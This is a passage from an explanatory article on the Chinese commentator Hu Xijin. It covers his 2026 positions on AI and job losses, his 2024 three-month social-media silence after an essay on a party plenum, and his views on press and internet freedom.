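Hu said he was writing as a private person answering a think tank because Chinese and American officials would never speculate in public about an extreme showdown. He hoped Chinese think tanks would publish proposals in reply. The post is almost useless as evidence about Chinese military policy, because by his own account officials don't discuss the question openly and he was only making a suggestion.

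### AI as a threat to jobs

Hu is far more cautious about AI inside China. On August 12, 2026, he announced he would boycott all fully AI-generated short dramas, serials that many people in China watch on their phones, and asked the public to join him. Kuai Keji's *希望大家跟进！胡锡进发文抵制AI短剧、大规模发展无人出租车* (2026) reports that he wanted to protect the jobs of human performers and writers and a centuries-old tradition. He compared the AI product to cheap animal feed. He exempted animation, which he considers a separate art.

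In the same post he said he would accept small trials of driverless taxis to develop the technology, but he opposed a large-scale rollout that would take away taxi drivers' living. He argued that if companies kept replacing workers this way, society would split into a tiny group that owned the capital and technology and a large majority without secure work.

Critics accused him of changing sides. According to an AI-generated article on the portal Sina, internet users said that in February he had praised an AI-made short film and told people to join AI instead of fearing it. The article doesn't link to the February post, so the charge is unproven.

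His later writing shows a smaller adjustment. On August 31 Hunan Satellite TV, a state-owned broadcaster, began showing China's first full-length AI-generated drama series in prime time. The series, a fantasy based on a sequel to the classic novel *Journey to the West*, led the ratings among provincial channels in its slot. In Kuai Keji's *胡锡进发文谈AIGC长剧《后西游记》* (2026), Hu describes it as an upgrade of 3D animation and a sign of technical progress, since fantasy dramas already used a lot of computer graphics. He did not call for a boycott, but he pleaded with the industry not to move on to realistic dramas and cinema films, where AI would displace actors.

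This position is narrower than the one he took in August, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that he is a mouthpiece. A state broadcaster had put the technology in its best slot, and he was asking it and others to go no further.

He gave his fullest argument on October 3 in *胡锡进：AI很快取代大部分工作岗位* (2026), after hearing people say over holiday dinners that AI would take most jobs within ten to twenty years. Hu replied that society would never allow it. He argued that new jobs must appear as fast as AI removes old ones, and that some occupations should become protected zones that AI companies cannot freely enter. He also said that companies whose AI outcompetes human labour should pay more tax to fund public welfare. If AI enriched a small elite and left the majority without an income, he wrote, that would be "naked social Darwinism".

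The essay doesn't say which occupations deserve protection, who would choose them or how high the tax should be. It ends by telling readers to learn to use AI and not to wait for the government and society to save them. That is reasonable advice for an individual, but it seems odd after several paragraphs that ask the government and society to do so.

In November he became more worried. On November 7 he discussed a video about Americans smashing delivery robots, supposedly because the machines took people's jobs. Hu pointed out in *胡锡进：要让AI真正服务于大众，而不是毁掉一个又一个行业的岗位* (2026) that the vandals in American news reports mostly objected to robots that blocked traffic and bumped into pedestrians. He thought the embellished version appealed to viewers because the fear about jobs was real. But he asked everyone to be optimistic, arguing that a socialist country ought to be able to handle the problem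 better than any other.

Three weeks later he responded to a long essay on AI by Feng Ji, producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Feng feared that AI would take almost all intellectual work. Hu called this the gravest of warnings and said that AI might not go that far, but that the worry was far from groundless. Ifeng's *胡锡进：防止AI变成“人类之癌”，保护工作岗位刻不容缓* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must prevent AI from becoming "humanity's cancer". He stressed the word "prevent" because he did not think AI was a cancer yet.

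He also warned readers not to assume AI would naturally create plenty of new jobs, as earlier technologies had. In October he had compared AI to the steam engine and the internet and said it should bring similar progress. He now agreed with Feng that its effect on employment was fundamentally different, and he wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology, starting with the urgent task of protecting jobs.

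Hu said AI might escape human control and do harm because of corporate interests and competition between countries. The warning about competition is hard to reconcile with what he had written in the summer, when he celebrated Yang and Liang as standard-bearers against America and proposed missile strikes to defend the data centres. He could reply that China should build the most capable models and then limit how employers use them. But he has not explained how Chinese companies would keep up if the government closed off parts of their home market, or who would persuade the Americans to slow down.

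## When has he been stopped from posting, and why?

In 2024, Hu wrote a cheerful post about the party's economic plans and then stopped posting on social media for three months. Individual pieces of his had disappeared before, and Twitter had once locked his account, but this was his first known silence on every platform at once. His 2026 calls to restrain AI do not seem to have got him into trouble.

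### Deleted pieces and a locked account

In 2014 Hu wrote about a brief period when the Great Firewall stopped blocking Google. Censors quickly removed the piece, according to William Farris, a former Google legal director cited by Global Voices (2024). Farris thinks they objected to Hu's description of how excited people were to have Google back.

In the column that disappeared from the Global Times in November 2021, Hu complained more broadly that journalists had faced "increasing restrictions for some time" and that interference could make the media lose credibility and "combat effectiveness". He wanted Chinese papers to have room to find their own ways of supporting the country's policies, not to become like the New York Times or the BBC.

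Three days after publication, Gallo could not find the column on either the English or the Chinese website, and the paper had deleted its tweet linking to it. Hu was still the editor, so he may have withdrawn the column himself, whether or not he was ordered to. He did not immediately answer Gallo's questions about it.

In July 2022, Twitter removed an English tweet in which Hu threatened Nancy Pelosi's plane. He wrote that the PLA had "the right to forcibly dispel" the plane and its American escort. Mediaite's *Threat Against Nancy Pelosi Tweeted by Chinese Propaganda Writer Removed* reported that the text was soon replaced by a notice saying that the tweet had violated Twitter's rules.

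Hu said that Twitter had also blocked his account and that he had to delete the tweet to unlock it. Twitter had not commented when Reuters published *Chinese nationalist commentator deletes Pelosi tweet after Twitter blocks account* (2022), so Hu is the only source for the lock. The notice confirms that Twitter objected to the tweet. He kept his account and posted there almost daily until 2024.

Hu had phrased the threat more personally on Weibo, where he wrote "I think it is okay too to shoot down Pelosi's plane". In the English version, he wrote about what the PLA had a right to do, which was easier to mistake for an official warning. An Instagram post on July 31 claimed that China was threatening to shoot Pelosi down, and PolitiFact pointed out that the statement came from a commentator, not the Chinese government.

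### The post of July 22, 2024

In July 2024 Xi Jinping presided over the third plenum, or full meeting, of the party Central Committee's five-year term. Third plenums have often set the direction of economic policy, and this one adopted a long decision on reform. Four days later Hu published an essay about it called "The Removal of this Key Phrase is a Historic Change".

Hu noticed that the new decision left out the phrase "public ownership as the mainstay", which had appeared in the account of a similar meeting in 2013 and in important party documents since. He concluded that private and public ownership had "become truly equal in their status", and that neither was still the mainstay or the leading force.

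He supported this with other parts of the decision, which promised lasting and equal protection for all kinds of property and the same penalties for violating anyone's property rights. The decision also announced a law to promote the private sector, which Hu expected by 2029, the party's deadline for all the reforms in the document.

Hu thought the change would matter in practice. State firms usually came first when officials awarded big projects or banks made loans, he wrote, and some industries were closed to private companies altogether. He also mocked people who had recently said that the private economy had done its historical job and should gradually withdraw, writing, "How ridiculous those voices seem today" (translation by Global Voices).

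The party's English translation, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), confirms many of the details. It says that firms under all forms of ownership will have equal access to land, capital and other inputs, compete "on an equal footing" and receive equal legal protection. It also mentions the promotion law and the 2029 deadline.

But the same document gives the two sectors different roles. The party commits to "consolidating and developing" the public sector and to "encouraging, supporting, and guiding" the private one. It wants state companies to "get stronger, do better, and grow bigger", and it steers state capital towards industries vital to national security and the wider economy. It promises private firms fair access to the competitive parts of infrastructure, which leaves natural monopolies such as railways and the power grid in a separate category.

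It also promises to uphold China's "basic socialist economic systems". China's constitution defines the basic economic system as one in which public ownership is the mainstay, so omitting the phrase from one document did not mean the party had abandoned the idea.

Hu had therefore confused equal treatment with equal status. The decision offers private companies a good deal of equal treatment, at least on paper, but it does not say that the state sector has lost its leading place. Looking for missing slogans was a reasonable method, because the party drafts these texts with great care and people who follow Chinese politics routinely do the same. His mistake was to treat one missing slogan as proof of a historic change when the surrounding text suggested otherwise.

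### What happened next

Critics on the left immediately attacked the essay. Some cited the constitution and accused Hu of deliberately misleading the public. Conservative bloggers said Hu, a party member, was "blatantly violating the political discipline of the party", according to The Independent's *Top Chinese nationalist commentator mysteriously absent online after questioning economic policy*. The political scientist Wen-Ti Sung later said that the party's new disciplinary rules explicitly forbid people like Hu from "jumping the gun" in this way.

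Hu kept posting after the essay disappeared. His last post on X, on July 26, was about the opening of the Paris Olympics, and his last on Weibo came a day later. Hu, who usually posted several times a day, then stopped posting on both platforms.

The Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao was the first to report Hu's silence. When the paper contacted him, he neither confirmed nor denied a ban. "I personally don't want to say anything," he replied. "You can just read what's online. Please understand."

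Bloomberg's *Ex-China Editor Hu Banned on Social Media After Post on Economy* gave the most direct early account of a ban, citing one unnamed person described only as familiar with the matter. This person said that Hu's accounts had been suspended because of the plenum essay and that the authorities wanted to limit public discussion of the subject, but did not say how long the ban would last. No official explanation has come to light. One Weibo influencer noted that Hu's account lacked the label that marks a banned user, and guessed that he was writing a self-criticism for the party.

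Hu was still silent in September, so ThePrint's *Hu Xijin, former editor of China's Global Times, 'banned' from social media* (2024) was wrong, or at least incomplete, in reporting that the ban would last 30 days.

Liu Jipeng, who heads a finance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, then gave a much more specific account in a video. He said that Hu had acknowledged the ban, that it would end on October 27 and that Hu would use the time to study and become "more mature". The video and Weibo reports about it were soon deleted too, according to *胡锡进受访承认遭禁言 相关视频报道在微博遭404* in Outsight China Daily, a Chinese-language news digest.

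Liu's version is second-hand, but it is the best evidence about the length of the ban. October 27 is exactly three months after Hu's last Weibo post before the ban, and Hu returned four days later. Liu also gave his name, unlike Bloomberg's source.

The cause is less certain. RealTime Mandarin's *#185*, a newsletter for students of Chinese, describes a rival theory based on Hu's last Weibo post. In it, he demanded a full investigation into how CSC Financial, an investment bank, hired an intern who filmed himself driving a Porsche to work and playing golf in the afternoon. The intern had also leaked confidential details of three planned stock market listings. He was rumoured to be the son of a retired senior politician, and some people thought Hu had offended someone powerful.

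The timing favours this theory, because Hu stopped posting right after writing about the intern, five days after writing about the plenum. But propaganda officials could easily have taken five days to decide what to do about a well-known party member. The rest of the evidence favours the plenum. Bloomberg's source named it as the cause, and Hu's essay about it is the post that disappeared. According to a headline from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, listed in the same digest as Liu's account, Hu would study to understand the party leadership's documents accurately, which fits a dispute over the plenum better than a quarrel about an intern.

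Hu also went silent on X, where no Chinese platform controls accounts, so the restriction went beyond a technical block on one account. Either someone told him to stop posting everywhere or he decided it would be unwise to carry on abroad.

The wider crackdown on economic commentary makes the plenum explanation even more plausible. Wang (2024), in *China Media Bulletin 184*, reports that the authorities stopped some influential analysts from publishing or gaining followers that year and warned economists not to speak ill of the economy. The usual offence was pessimism, but Hu had praised the party's plan and predicted that it would help private business. His mistake was apparently to say what the leadership meant before it had explained the plan itself.

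### Few sympathisers

Hu had critics across the political spectrum. Leftists saw him as a propaganda veteran who had misread a founding principle of the system. The influencer who guessed at a self-criticism also wrote that Hu could smooth things over on other subjects but must not meddle in policy. Nationalists had already attacked him as too liberal, for instance when he defended the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring against a boycott over packaging that supposedly looked Japanese.

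Liberals criticized Hu just as harshly. The political cartoonist Badiucao drew on the old joke about Hu and the frisbee, showing the frisbee killing the dog that had tried to catch it. The journalist Jia Jia called the silence a "self-inflicted backlash", arguing that the authorities had long given the Global Times more latitude than other Chinese media, and that its commercial nationalism was running into trouble as official limits tightened.

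Investors who blamed Hu for encouraging people to buy Chinese shares were especially hostile. "Please don't let him out," one commenter begged the country's leaders. Kong Qingdong, a nationalist professor at Peking University, was a rare exception. In the third week of Hu's absence, he observed that none of Hu's many fans had shed a tear.

Some observers worried more about the precedent than about Hu. Sung told Bloomberg that if a man with three decades in state media could cross a red line, nobody in China could be sure where the lines were. This seems right, though Hu also took a larger risk than most people would by interpreting a major party document within days of its publication.

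### The return

Hu reappeared on Weibo on October 31, 2024, after 96 days. His first post praised a new bridge over the Chaobai River, which shortened the journey between Beijing and Dachang in neighbouring Hebei province. In *Hu Xijin's Comeback to Weibo*, Koetse counted more than 9,000 comments, many of them friendly. One reader wrote that he regularly cursed Hu's posts but had missed him.

Some accounts date the comeback to November 1, when Hu described a long drive through Henan and Shanxi provinces. He wrote about ancient tombs, 5,000 years of Chinese civilisation and the site of a Communist victory over Japanese troops in 1937. He also posted a photograph of himself as a new soldier in 1978, but did not explain his absence. The China Media Project noticed that the Global Times had kept his column on its home page throughout, and took this as a sign that the punishment was always meant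 to be temporary. His X account was still inactive at that point.

He was cautious at first. His two posts on Donald Trump's election victory that November were one sentence each, and some readers complained that his writing had lost its "soul". But he also contradicted himself again that month. On November 3, after the organisers of a mathematics competition disqualified a 17-year-old vocational student for breaking the rules on collaboration, he criticised the public excitement over her reaching the last stage. In June he had accused people who doubted her of having dark minds. The June post has also disappeared, though Hu had an obvious reason to delete it himself.

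English-language news reports do not mention another ban since then, though a short suspension could have passed unnoticed.

### What he thinks the limits should be

Hu has argued for looser controls since well before his own ban. In 2016 he told Quartz that the Great Firewall was temporary, but that China could not yet do without it. He imagined a future in which a stronger China won the argument and other countries built firewalls against Chinese ideas. He also defended the party's demand that year for greater loyalty from the media, saying the press had gone too far when Weibo was at its height.

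After the ban, he returned to the subject in two posts on October 10 and 14, most likely in 2025, calling for "tolerance and freedom within the constitutional order". In the second, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated as *Hu Xijin: Silence is not gold*, he wrote that many people had become far more cautious on social media or had stopped posting.

On November 8, 2025, China's Journalists' Day, Hu criticised local governments that keep reporters away from accidents and other breaking news. The police or another agency investigates, then issues a short statement in white text on a blue background, which is often the only account the public gets. Hu called this "highly unacceptable" and said it weakened society's ability to withstand pressure. He added that journalists were a supporting force for social order "under Party leadership". The China Media Project pointed out that his old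 newspaper covered a police investigation of a Taiwanese legislator that week by reproducing and summarising a blue notice.

Hu directed this complaint at local governments, much as he had in the lost column of 2021, and both times he argued that a freer press would serve the party better. He was once a reporter himself, so he is probably sincere about wanting reporters at the scene. But he does not criticize the central leadership, which sets the rules under which local officials shut reporters out.

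His fullest statement came on July 19, 2026, in a post on Ifeng that called the internet part of the "infrastructure" of modern democracy. Hu wrote that it had given ordinary people a voice they never had before and had become the main place where the public holds others to account. Nobody should weaken this scrutiny for any reason, he said. He then proposed some rules for it:

- Critics should not twist a person's words out of context, and should usually accept the speaker's own explanation of a disputed remark.
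- They should not hound ordinary people over ordinary mistakes or publish their private details.
- They should argue about the issue without personal attacks or guesses about motives.
- Except in extreme cases such as faked degrees, they should not dig up the distant past to discredit someone.
- Everyone should uphold the constitutional order under the party's leadership while helping to create a relaxed atmosphere.

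Most of this advice is sensible, though Hu had called Japan's prime minister an evil witch only eight months earlier. He would also benefit more than most people from the rule about old remarks, because his critics often quote his earlier posts against him.

The larger problem is that all five rules apply only to internet users. None limits what a censor may delete, requires a platform to give reasons, or lets a banned author appeal. If everyone had followed them in July 2024, Hu's critics might have been more polite about his essay, but the authorities could still have silenced him for three months without explaining why.
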